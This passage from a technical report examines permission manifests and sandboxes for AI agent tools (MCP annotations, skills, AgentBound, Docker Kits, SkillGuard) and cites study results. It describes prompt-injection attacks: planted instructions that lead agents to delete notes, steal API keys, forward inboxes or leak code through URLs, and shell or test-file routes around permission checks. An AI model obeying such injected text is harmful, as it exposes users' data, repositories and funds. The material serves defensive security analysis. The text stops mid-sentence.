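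Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April to consider these ideas, though the group can only make recommendations. The charter adds a proposal called tool resolution. Currently, a file tool that reads or deletes depending on one argument has to carry the annotations for its most dangerous use. With tool resolution, the host could send the server the arguments of a planned call and get back annotations for that call alone. This would avoid many unnecessary warnings, but the host would still have to trust the server's annotations.

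The specification of July 28, 2026 did not change the annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them, and the four fields have the same defaults as before. As of November 28, Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed none of the annotation proposals as accepted or final.

The July release did change elicitation, the MCP process for asking the user a question. The server sends the question through the host, and the user can accept, decline or dismiss it. Earlier versions needed a connection that stayed open. Now the server answers a tool call with a request for input, and the host repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase said its tools would be able to confirm with the user before running a query that deletes data. Elicitation can do more than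 a hint because the server can hold off on an action until it receives an answer.

The specification also allows a server to offer only the tools that the user's credentials permit. If the library upgrader's user supplied a read-only token, for example, the server could leave `push_branch` off the list. The tool list would then reflect what the agent can access more closely than any annotation does. But servers don't have to do this. Hosts don't have to ask the user before a tool call either, because the specification only recommends that a person always be able to refuse one.

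### The allowed-tools field in skills

A skill's SKILL.md file begins with a block of metadata that can include an `allowed-tools` field. The Agent Skills specification defines this field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run" and marks it as experimental, with support that may vary between agents. In December 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and gave the field as an example.

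As a skill, the library upgrader could begin like this:

```yaml
---
name: library-upgrader
description: Moves a project to the current version of a library
compatibility: Requires git and access to the internet
allowed-tools: Read Bash(git *)
---
```

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the last field lets the model read files and run any shell command that starts with "git" without asking the user. The model can still call every other tool under the user's ordinary settings, which may require a prompt first. If the user has turned prompts off, the model can run any command, even though the skill lists only git.

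A skill with an empty "allowed tools" list has the same access as one that lists every tool. The list only changes how often the user is asked for permission. The field's name is misleading because it sounds like a complete list of the tools a skill can use, and someone used to Android would take a short list as a sign that the skill has little access.

An entry can also allow more than it seems to. For example, `Bash(git *)` lets an agent push to any repository that the user's credentials can reach and start other programs through git aliases. In the running example, the user refused the manifest's line for shell commands, but the skill's publisher has pre-approved part of the same access without asking the user.

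There is a reasonable case for the field, though it is weaker when the model starts the skill itself. The field spares users several tedious prompts in the middle of a routine job, and a user who starts a skill has arguably agreed to what it does. But Anthropic notes that Claude automatically invokes some of the skills bundled with Claude Code when they are relevant. If an agent does this with a stranger's skill, the user may never have seen its list.

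The `compatibility` line comes closer to stating what access the skill needs, but it is ordinary text that no host enforces. A program would have to interpret that text to learn that the skill uses the internet. Agent Skills says most skills don't need the line.

### How many tools have annotations

Two studies from the summer of 2026 counted annotations on servers in the official MCP registry, a public list where publishers add their servers. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, covered remote servers. They took a snapshot on July 27 and requested the tool list from all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any tools. A little over half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

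Of these tools, 26.0% had no annotations and 61.7% had all four fields. However, a single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools, and every one of its 44,227 tools had all four fields. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no annotations and 30.3% had all four.

Many of the annotations also carry little information. `destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8% of tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Only 3.1% of all tools were marked destructive, or 3.2% without the dominant publisher. Tools without annotations count as destructive by default, so a host that followed the defaults would have to treat at least 29% of tools as destructive, including the 3.1% marked that way and the 26.0% with no annotations.

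*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested 400 servers drawn at random from 7,258 that run on the user's own machine and are published through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript packages. The study launched each server once, without credentials or repairs, and 195 worked. Most of the others never started, and 53 needed credentials. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of those tools had no annotations.

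The 26.0% and 58.8% figures describe different software. Trofimov and Novikov left out servers with no remote address, while Afsar tested only local ones. Much of the difference is due to the dominant publisher, and excluding it raises the remote figure from 26.0% to 47.2%.

The remaining gap of almost 12 percentage points may not mean much. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. The result therefore depends on the choices of at most 194 publishers, and a few large servers affect it heavily. One server offered 300 tools, nearly 11% of the total, so if its publisher had made the opposite choice, the figure would have moved by about 11 points.

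Afsar also ran the same test on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand. Sixteen of them worked, and 41.5% of the tools on those servers had no annotations. Surveys of popular servers are therefore likely to overstate how common annotation is. A fair estimate is that around half of the tools in the registry, excluding the dominant publisher's, have no annotations. Neither study tested whether the existing annotations were correct.

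### Destructive tools that nobody confirms

Missing annotations would matter less if the host or the server asked the user before anything destructive happened. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examines how often either one does. In one example, a database server has a tool that deletes a whole database. The server first asks the user through elicitation, but if the host can't pass on the question, the server deletes the database anyway. Several popular hosts, including Cline and LibreChat, neither pass on such questions nor ask the user themselves by default.

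For the server side, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry. They counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models classified the sampled tools by reading the code, and a third settled disagreements. In a check of 60 tools, two people agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. The estimates for all destructive tools were:

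| What the server does before a destructive action | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't pass on the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two rows add up to 90% (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%), but the split between them is much less certain. People checking the labels also thought that some "destructive" actions, such as renaming a project, were reversible.

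The study also compared the default settings of 41 open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. Only seven hosts prompted the user before ordinary MCP calls. Qwen Code used a language model to decide whether to allow a call, and in Codex CLI the decision depended on annotations. The other 32 hosts, including all the SDKs, had no approval step by default.

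A destructive annotation made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts, which either prompted regardless or never prompted. VS Code does skip its confirmation prompt for tools marked read-only. The maintainers had called confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, which may be true, but few of these hosts used annotations to decide when to prompt.

Yao and colleagues then paired the destructive tools in their sample with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, the tool would run by default without enforced human approval, rising to 74.9% when SDKs were included. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the application figure to 47.5%, although the team had to rely on documentation for those seven. These are shares of possible combinations, not of actual calls, and users can change the defaults.

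Some server developers deliberately leave confirmation to the host, but many hosts don't ask for it. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips confirmation by default, its developers explain, "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves."

To see what an attacker could do with this, the team ran agents on four SDKs that had no approval step. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of five low-cost models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. When the tool had only a destructive annotation, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. Another version required the argument `confirm=true`. When the planted text didn't mention this argument, models still set it and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. More capable models might resist such instructions better, but the server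 would accept the same argument from any model.

The team also calculated what would happen with different defaults. For the 25 applications, the results were:

| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's annotations mark it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
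| Every server refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The last column covers tools that the team's software flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. Better support for elicitation would achieve little, because so few servers use it. Prompting for every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive would work much better, and it follows the defaults that MCP has had since 2025. But users would see far more prompts about harmless tools and might stop reading them.

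The 5.4% is probably too low. It covers only flagged tools, and the share across all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6% if it included the destructive tools that the software missed. Yao and colleagues also assume honest servers, and they measured annotations when they had almost no effect on prompts. If every host skipped its prompt for tools marked safe, publishers would have a reason to mark more tools safe, including destructive ones. Spahr-Summers's question about untrusted hints would then matter much more than it does now.

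Making every server refuse would sometimes block calls that the user had just approved, because a server can't tell whether the host has already asked the user. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare to servers that they obtain human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only when nobody had asked.

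## Manifests that a sandbox enforces

Three designs from 2026 are closer to an Android manifest. A declaration is a request, and a program outside the model blocks anything that hasn't been approved. AgentBound, a research system, confines MCP servers; Docker's Sandbox Kit Specification covers a whole agent and its tools; and SkillGuard covers skills. Some are much harder to bypass than others.

### From a capability to a folder

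A local MCP server normally runs with all the privileges of the agent that started it, so a weather server can read the user's SSH keys, which log the user in to other machines. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead starts each server in a container with no privileges, then adds the access that its manifest lists and the user approves. The server's code doesn't have to change.

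The manifest is a JSON file with a short description of the server and a list of capabilities from a fixed set of 18. Typical entries are `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`, for reading files, and `mcp.ac.system.exec`, for running commands. To choose the set, the team collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and matched them to Android permissions. They then dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone and added desktop ones, such as reading environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts).

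These entries are very general, so the user has to fill in the details. In the paper's main example, an agent writes documentation for a codebase using two MCP servers, one for files and one for web pages:

1. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing files. The web server's manifest lists outgoing network access.
2. When the agent first runs, it has to turn each entry into a runtime permission, such as a particular folder with read-only access or an exact web address.
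3. The user sees these permissions in a dialog and approves reading the codebase, writing the README file and contacting the documentation site.
4. AgentBound starts each server with those permissions only. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound aborts the run.

Let $M$ be the capabilities in the manifest and $S_c$ the resources that the user approves for capability $c$. Granted access is then

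$$G = \{(c, r) : c \in M,\ r \in S_c\}.$$

Declared access $D$ is far larger, because an entry for reading files covers every file on the machine. The manifest rules out whole types of access, and the user narrows what remains. If the server only ever contacts one web service, the publisher can do some of this narrowing in advance by writing that service's address into the manifest. If the folders change from run to run, the user has to consent again each time.

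AgentBound enforces the approved permissions in three ways. It mounts only the approved folders in the container, so the server can't access any others. It passes in only the approved environment variables, which matters because many servers receive their API keys this way. For the network, it looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts, adds a firewall rule to allow traffic to each one, and blocks all other outgoing traffic.

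The network step probably has two weak points. First, AgentBound installs the server's package before it closes the network, and npm packages can run scripts during installation, so a malicious one might send data out before then. Second, many websites share IP addresses, and a firewall that checks only addresses can't tell those sites apart. It also couldn't tell one GitHub repository from another, so it wouldn't limit the library upgrader to the chosen repository.

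### Generating manifests for 296 servers

Existing MCP servers don't have these manifests, so the team built a generator. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars on PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and could download 296. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation and drafted five manifests, which GPT-5 merged into one. The team did this twice for every server, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, for $99.25 in total.

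In the finished manifests, 83.1% of servers requested outgoing network access, 79.6% requested access to environment variables, 74.1% requested permission to read files and 49.3% to write them. Using Android's permission vocabulary, the generator also gave a few servers permissions such as reading text messages. Those servers control a phone through a developer tool on the computer, so they need permission to run commands instead.

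The paper's headline figure of 80.9% accuracy comes from developers' reviews of a small share of the 296 servers' manifests. Bühler and colleagues posted the manifests for the top 96 servers on their GitHub pages and asked the developers to check them. Developers didn't respond to 74% of these requests. They accepted 17.7% of the manifests and rejected 4.2%, and another 4.2% were still under discussion. These percentages imply 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, and 17 out of 21 is 80.9%. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical.

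In the rejections and comments, one developer said that a server listed as reading files in fact called only web services. Another wanted the environment entry limited to the variables the server uses, but AgentBound leaves that limit to the consent step. Some suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, as Chrome does.

The paper reports that the generator found 100% of capabilities because no developer pointed out a missing one. The team's other check makes this hard to believe. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for the top 48 of the same 96 servers, each spending eight hours on 24 servers. Compared with these manifests, the generated ones left out 23 capabilities and added 6 unnecessary ones. Developers who replied "It's accurate, thanks" may not have checked closely.

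The generator was 96.5% accurate when compared with hand-written manifests, but this figure overstates how well it performs. The comparison covered 17 yes-or-no decisions for each of 48 servers, or 816 in total, and the generator matched the researchers on 787. Most of these decisions are easy because hardly any server uses Bluetooth or the microphone. If the 48 servers resemble the full set, a generator that gave every server the same three lines (network, environment variables and reading files) would probably score about 90%.

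A better measure is how many manifests matched completely, which was 28 of 48. Another 14 differed by one capability, and the worst omitted four. Because most of the errors were omissions, a user who enforced these manifests would mainly find servers that didn't work until someone added the missing capabilities. The two researchers wrote manifests for different servers, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

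### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

The team first wrote a server that steals an SSH key. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With full enforcement, it couldn't read the key.

AgentBound was then tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on eight and failed on five. The last server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them.

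The sandbox stopped an attack in which a Google Maps server replaces Google's address with an attacker's while it runs. The firewall allowed only Google's address, so the connection failed. The sandbox also stopped an attack in which a tool's description changes after a few calls and tells the agent to collect API keys from a system file. The server had no access to that file, so the agent could not collect the keys.

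Every attack that the sandbox failed to stop either stayed within approved access or didn't access the system at all. For example, the tool description of a server that reports the time contained an instruction to send all cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's address. The agent would make the transfers through a different server, which was allowed to make them. A WeChat server had a flaw that let an attacker insert database commands, but its database access was approved because it needed the database for its normal work.

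Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound stopped every attack that targeted system resources and went beyond the approved limits. That is close to true by definition, though it does show that the enforcement works. The limits may not be this tight in practice, however. For the Google Maps server, the team used a manifest generated from the benign version, and they wrote the manifests for ten of the other servers during testing. An attacker who publishes a server also writes its manifest, and could list the malicious address alongside Google's and hope that the user approves both. AgentBound should help more when an attacker adds malicious code to a benign server without changing its manifest.

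Sandboxing adds little delay. Across five servers, the container added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to the start of a session, excluding installation. After that, operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, far less than the time a call to a language model takes.

### Why Docker put permissions in the image

A container image contains a program but not the rules it runs under. Docker's Sandbox Kit Specification, version 3, released on September 24, 2026, adds a place for the publisher's side of those rules. Dupuis says in *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* that he wrote the specification because no file recorded the access he gave his many agents. He grants that access one piece at a time, such as a folder, an overly broad token or a firewall rule opened wide to save time. Each piece seems reasonable, but without a record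 he can't hand the set-up to a colleague or compare it with last week's.

An operator can pin a container image by its digest, a code that identifies its exact contents, but this doesn't fix what the agent inside can access. *Docker Commits to Bringing the Sandbox Kit Spec to the CNCF* (2026) argues that this didn't matter much for an ordinary web service, which needed a network and a port and rarely changed, but that it matters for an agent.

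A Kit is an ordinary container image with a list of requests in one annotation, a labeled piece of text in the image's metadata. Pinning the image also pins the requests, and existing registries and scanners can handle the image. A "workload" Kit supplies the main environment, such as a coding agent, and a "mixin" Kit adds a tool to that environment, with the access the tool needs.

In the *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body that includes Docker, each request has a type and a version number. The types include network hosts, credentials, storage volumes and ports. The host approves or refuses each request. The Kit doesn't start if the host can't meet a required request, but the rest of it still runs if an optional one is refused.

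Docker's own software runs the Kit in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Dupuis thinks the shared kernel of ordinary containers is too weak a boundary for an agent that tries something else whenever it is blocked. He is willing to give an agent full administrator rights inside a microVM.

### The GitHub example line by line

Docker's example is a mixin for GitHub's command-line program. Its requests, which Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandbox Kits*, reproduces in full, work as follows:

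| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `type: com.docker.sandbox/network-policy@2` | Begins a network request, using version 2 of this type |
| `runtime:` and `allow:` | Begin the list of hosts the program wants to reach while it runs |
| `github.com` | Requests the GitHub website, with no limit on what the program does there |
| `hosts: [api.github.com]` | Requests GitHub's API, the address that programs use |
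| `methods: [GET, HEAD, POST, PATCH, PUT, DELETE]` | Limits the API request to these actions, which cover reading, creating, changing and deleting |
| `deny:` with `hosts: [api.github.com]` | Begins an exception for the API |
| `methods: [DELETE]` and `paths: [/repos/**]` | Blocks deletion at every API address that starts with `/repos/` |
| `type: com.docker.sandbox/credential@1` | Begins a separate request for a credential |
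| `optional: true` | Lets the Kit start without the credential |
| `service: github` | Picks the secret that the user has stored under this name |
| `phase: runtime` | Requests the credential for use while the program runs |
| `name: GH_TOKEN` | Names the environment variable in which the program looks for its token |
| `proxyManaged: true` | Keeps the real token outside the sandbox and puts a placeholder in the variable |
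| `inject:` with `domain: api.github.com` | Tells a proxy outside the sandbox to add the token to API requests |
| `header: Authorization` and `format: "Bearer %s"` | Specify where in the request the token goes and in what form |

The network request both allows and denies deletion. Deny rules override allow rules, so the agent can open a pull request but can't delete the repository. GitHub's API puts branches and comments under `/repos/` too, so the deny rule also prevents the agent from deleting those through the API.

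The remaining access is considerable. GitHub's API uses the PATCH method to change repository settings, including whether a repository is private, so an agent with a powerful enough token could make a private repository public without deleting anything. The example also treats all repositories alike, but rules can include paths, so the library upgrader's user could write one for the chosen repository alone. This is the first format described so far that could separate one GitHub repository from another. It can do so because the proxy handles the web request itself, which requires decrypting the traffic.

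The credential lines protect the token from theft. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to print its token, the agent can print only the placeholder. But the agent can still use the token, because the proxy adds it to every permitted API request, whoever prompted the request. A classic GitHub token is therefore still dangerous in a Kit, and storing a token with narrower permissions would be safer.

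Network and credential requests are separate, and Docker's *Build a tool mixin* warns that declaring a credential doesn't allow connections to its service. In version 3, a Kit that sends a credential to a host missing from its network rules fails to build. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) mentions this check in an account of making a Kit for Command Code, a coding agent not on Docker's built-in list.

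Bisi wrote this manifest as a customer of Command Code, not as its vendor. He read the agent's code and sent a test request to work out that it needs a single API host. His Kit allows that host and two for GitHub. It also includes a text file telling the agent not to work around refused connections. By this report's definitions, that file is a hint, though the sandbox enforces the lines around it.

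### Who approves a Kit and who runs it

On a user's own machine, Docker's program asks the user to approve a Kit's credential request and combines the Kit's network rules with the user's own. On Docker's hosted service, however, a Kit's network rules apply automatically when someone creates a sandbox, and users can't edit them, according to Docker's *Network policies*. Users can read the rules first, but they accept all of them by choosing the Kit, which is how Android handled permissions before 2015.

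These requests restrict nothing without a conforming runtime, a program that reads the annotation and enforces it as the specification requires. Anyone can download a Kit and start it with ordinary container software, which ignores the annotation. The Kit's program then gets whatever access the operator's usual settings allow, and the GitHub rules have no effect. Docker Sandboxes is the first conforming runtime. The specification comes with tests for both Kits and runtimes, so other companies can build their own.

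Docker still controls the format. In September it committed to contributing the specification to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the neutral body that oversees Kubernetes, and the foundation's chief technology officer welcomed the plan. On October 13, Bisi found that the project's governance file still listed Docker as maintainer and that neither announcement specified a CNCF maturity stage for the project.

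The foundation's entry stage for experimental projects is also called Sandbox. On November 10, CNCF (2026) highlighted two new projects at this stage, Agent Substrate and OpenShell. Docker's manifest format was not among them and was apparently still waiting to join. NVIDIA contributed OpenShell, an open-source runtime for agents, according to a separate post (CNCF, 2026). In late November, Docker's *Kits* still labeled the feature "Early Access" and noted that some request types need a later release or work only on a local sandbox.

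### SkillGuard's manifest

A skill is mostly text that the agent reads, so it has no process of its own to put in a container. *SkillGuard*, from June 2026, therefore checks the agent's tool calls. Its manifest lists permissions, each with an effect: allow, confirm (ask the user) or deny. With the fields that the paper defines, a made-up manifest for the library upgrader could include:

```json
{ "permissions": [
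  { "capability": "file.write", "effect": "allow",
    "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
  { "capability": "web.fetch", "effect": "allow" },
  { "capability": "commit.push", "effect": "confirm",
    "fallback_msg": "Push the upgrade branch?" } ] }
```

The agent may change files only in the user's project folder, and it may fetch web pages. Before it pushes a branch, the user can approve that one push, approve pushes for the whole session, or refuse.

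The permissions fall into eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system, secrets and the agent ecosystem. The last group covers actions that have no real equivalent on a phone, which are calling other tools, starting sub-agents and loading outside text into the model's context. As on Android, each permission has a protection level, such as "normal" for fetching a web page or "dangerous" for submitting data to a website.

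SkillGuard runs through hooks, which are points where an agent's host lets another program step in. Before each tool call, the host passes the call to SkillGuard, which determines what permission the call needs and checks it against the session's rules. Shell commands are harder because one command can do many things, so SkillGuard uses a language model to read the command and any scripts it runs, list the permissions they need, and check those too.

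In the paper's example, a skill for editing Word documents has an extra instruction to run `file_backup.py`, a script that sends the document to an attacker. The language model detects that the script submits data to a website, an action the manifest doesn't list, and SkillGuard blocks it.

The paper is less clear about what happens to undeclared access outside the tests. SkillGuard asks the user about it in one part of the paper and blocks it in another. If users can approve access that the manifest omits, the manifest no longer limits what they can grant, and it isn't quite a request in the sense used here.

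### How well SkillGuard worked

The researchers first checked whether their vocabulary covers what real skills do. They read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, and found explicit instructions to use some resource in 784 of them. Of 1,408 mentions of a resource, all but one (99.93%) fit a category they had already defined. This is a good result, but broad categories such as "file" and "web" make it fairly easy to achieve. The check doesn't measure whether anyone would write accurate manifests with the vocabulary.

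To test the defense, they took 50 cases from SkillInject, a set of ordinary skills paired with malicious versions. Each case had a "contextual" attack, which blends in with the skill's instructions, and an "obvious" one. Two of the researchers wrote manifests from the safe versions. These contained 171 permissions, an average of 7.4 per skill, so the 50 cases probably come from only about 23 different skills. Three agents then ran everything with and without SkillGuard, using fairly small models, and a larger model judged the outcomes:

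| Agent | Contextual attacks that succeeded, without → with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded, without → with SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| Total | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

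SkillGuard reduced the overall success rate of contextual attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% and of obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. With Gemini CLI, more than half of the contextual attacks still worked. Few attacks on Claude Code succeeded even without SkillGuard, partly because it refused more often and partly because it failed to finish many tasks, including malicious ones.

The paper calls the loss of legitimate work slight, but all of it occurred with Codex CLI, which failed eight more tasks out of 41. The researchers suggest that the manifests lacked permissions these tasks needed. If so, two people left out needed permissions even though they had studied the skills closely and were free to run them first. An ordinary publisher with less time would presumably leave out more, at least until users complained.

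SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on average. Its effect on run time depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Claude Code tended to give up, and its average run fell from 338 seconds to 193. Codex CLI tended to make a new plan, which raised its average from 190 seconds to 365.

In the tests, the researchers automatically approved every request that a manifest declared. They describe the results as a lower bound on the protection, since a real user might refuse a suspicious request. This holds for declared access, but if SkillGuard asked real users about undeclared access, some would approve it, and attacks that failed in the tests would succeed.

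The attacks that got through mostly used permissions the skill needed anyway. One email skill told the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", which requires the same permissions as sending an ordinary email. A document skill replaced politically sensitive words, using only the permission to edit documents. The researchers propose limiting network permissions to particular domains, as AgentBound and Docker already do. That would stop some attacks, but probably not the email one, because the forwarded messages would go through the same email service as legitimate ones.

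### Comparing the three designs

| | AgentBound | Docker Kits | SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One local MCP server | An agent and its tools | A skill |
| Who writes the manifest | The server's publisher, perhaps from a generated draft | Whoever builds the Kit, who may be a customer | The skill's publisher; the researchers in the tests |
| Who approves | The user, who picks each folder and web address | The host, which asks the user about credentials; network rules apply automatically on Docker's hosted service | The host for "allow" entries, the user for "confirm" |
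| What blocks access | Container mounts, a list of environment variables and a firewall | A microVM and a proxy outside it | Hooks in the agent's host |
| What must be trusted | Docker, the Linux kernel and the software that runs the server's package | The runtime, the microVM and the proxy, which holds the real credentials | The host's hooks, the matching of tools to permissions, and a language model for shell commands |

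The systems differ most in what must be trusted. AgentBound's firewall and Docker's proxy don't interpret a program's intentions, so hidden text can't change what they allow. SkillGuard relies on a language model to judge shell commands, and an attacker can try to write a script that the model judges incorrectly. Once the host has started the script, SkillGuard can't stop it.

However, SkillGuard can distinguish actions that look the same from outside the agent, such as writing a file and starting a sub-agent, and can prompt about each. AgentBound's firewall detects only that a server is contacting an approved address. An operator could reasonably run an agent with SkillGuard inside a Docker sandbox, which would still block connections to an unapproved host if the language model missed a malicious script.

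All three put a heavy burden on the person who approves. AgentBound requires the most work, since the user must decide which folder and address each server gets, although these decisions at least concern the user's own files. A Docker Kit comes with its hosts already filled in, so it is easier to accept but harder for a newcomer to judge. Someone who has never used GitHub's API is unlikely to notice that a rule against deletion still lets an agent make a private repository public.

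## What a permission list can and cannot express

A sandbox can enforce only the distinctions a manifest's vocabulary can express. AgentBound's 18 capabilities are broad, while a Docker Kit can limit an agent to certain web addresses and request methods. More precise entries reduce what the library upgrader can do to a repository. They help less when the danger comes from a combination of entries, or from what the agent does with access it needs.

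### Three ways to allow network access

Suppose the user gives the library upgrader a classic GitHub token, which works for all of the user's repositories, and the agent reaches GitHub through its API. If only the network entry restricts the agent, its wording matters a great deal:

| Network entry | What the agent can do to the chosen repository | What else it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Anything the token allows | The user's other repositories and every other server |
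| `api.github.com` | Anything the token allows through the API | The user's other repositories and everyone's public ones |
| `api.github.com`, GET, `/repos/user/project/**` | Read it | Nothing |
| The same, plus POST to `/repos/user/project/pulls` | Read it and open a pull request from an existing branch | Nothing |

Naming the host keeps the agent away from an attacker's own server. But a hijacked agent could still post private code as a comment on the attacker's public GitHub repository, because the request would go to the approved host. Adding a path to the permission prevents this.

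A method and a path still leave out part of the request. When the upgrader changes a file through the API, the path identifies the repository and the file, but the branch name is in the body. A rule that lets the agent write to a new branch also lets it write to the main branch. GitHub has a second API, GraphQL, which receives every request as a POST to one address, whether the request reads an issue or deletes a branch. Docker's rule against DELETE requests under `/repos/` doesn't cover that address. A token limited to one repository would help with GraphQL, because GitHub applies the token's limits to both APIs.

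An agent limited to reading can still leak data, because the address of a web page it requests can carry it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen information, even if it only loads an image. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) adds that a user who approves a "web search" tool approves every address and query it may send, and that agent interfaces often shorten addresses, which hides the stolen data.

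The same paper argues that a list of approved sites is impractical for tools that have to search widely. That's true of a research assistant, but the library upgrader needs only one documentation site, which its publisher can list. Stolen code could then reach only people who can see that site's traffic.

### How a shell makes other entries uninformative

The upgrader's manifest asked for "any command" in a shell, and the user refused. If the user had agreed, most of the other lines would have stopped mattering. Let $H$ be everything that the shell's user account can touch, and $E$ the access that the other entries allow. Then

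$$R = H \cup E,$$

and $R = H$ whenever $E$ lies inside $H$, which it usually does. A manifest that lists one folder and a manifest that lists fifty then give the agent the same reachable access.

According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), Gemini's file tool checks paths in its own code, Codex uses a kernel sandbox and Claude asks for approval, but these checks apply only to particular tools, and the shell bypasses all three. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that legitimately uses a shell to run tests and search code. Any command it runs can also read the API keys in its environment and contact other servers. An attacker could put suggested commands in a project's README and wait for the agent to try them.

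Listing the permitted commands is only a partial fix, because other ordinary commands besides git can start programs. Even the harmless-looking `find` has an option that runs a program on every file it finds. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes such "read-only" commands among the hard cases for a permission system.

Two narrow entries can also combine to give an agent the equivalent of shell access. A better library upgrader would run the project's tests before opening a pull request, so its publisher might replace "any command" with "run the tests". But the agent can also edit the repository, which includes the tests, so it can write any program into a test file and then run the tests.

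The solution is to restrict the process that runs the shell, as a container or microVM does. If those limits allow access $L$, a shell inside them reaches at most $H \cap L$, and the entries for folders and network hosts are meaningful again because they apply to every command. Anyone who sees a shell entry in a manifest therefore has to find out where the host enforces the other entries.

### The lethal trifecta

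Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. Language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, so an attacker can use a web page or an email to instruct the agent to find private data and send it out. In Willison's simplest example, the attacker emails an assistant that reads the user's email and asks it to forward the user's password resets.

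Each part is common and useful by itself, so a reviewer who checks tools one at a time can approve all of them and still create the trifecta. Label each tool $t$ with the parts it supplies, $\ell(t) \subseteq \{\text{private}, \text{untrusted}, \text{outward}\}$. A session with the set of tools $T$ is exposed if

$$\bigcup_{t \in T} \ell(t) = \{\text{private}, \text{untrusted}, \text{outward}\}.$$

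A publisher knows $\ell(t)$ for its own tools but not the rest of $T$, which depends on what else the user has installed. In their March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers likewise call the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server." They cite an attack that researchers built from a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a separate tool for running code. An accurate manifest for the calendar server couldn't have listed that combination.

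With a private repository, the library upgrader would have all three parts of the trifecta even if it couldn't open pull requests. It can read private code, the documentation it fetches may contain hidden instructions, and it can send code out in the URLs it requests. If the repository is public and the token covers nothing else, the upgrader lacks access to private data, so the trifecta is incomplete.

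A manifest can still help by labeling which tools receive untrusted text and which send data out. MCP's `openWorldHint` doesn't separate the two, which is one reason for the newer proposals. With separate labels, once a tool had brought untrusted text into a session, a host could require approval for anything that sends data out during the rest of that session. Like the existing hints, the labels would help only if the host could trust them.

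### Rules on which tool may follow which

A composition policy restricts sequences of calls. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define it as a function on pairs of tools,

$$\rho : \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{T} \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}, \text{audit}\},$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all tools and $\rho(t_i, t_j)$ determines whether the agent may call $t_j$ after $t_i$ in the same run. "Audit" presumably means allowing the call and recording it for review. Their example is a tool that reads files followed by a tool that sends email, neither of which is malicious alone.

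Suppose the library upgrader works on a private repository and can also report bugs by commenting on the library's public repository. An operator might choose these rules:

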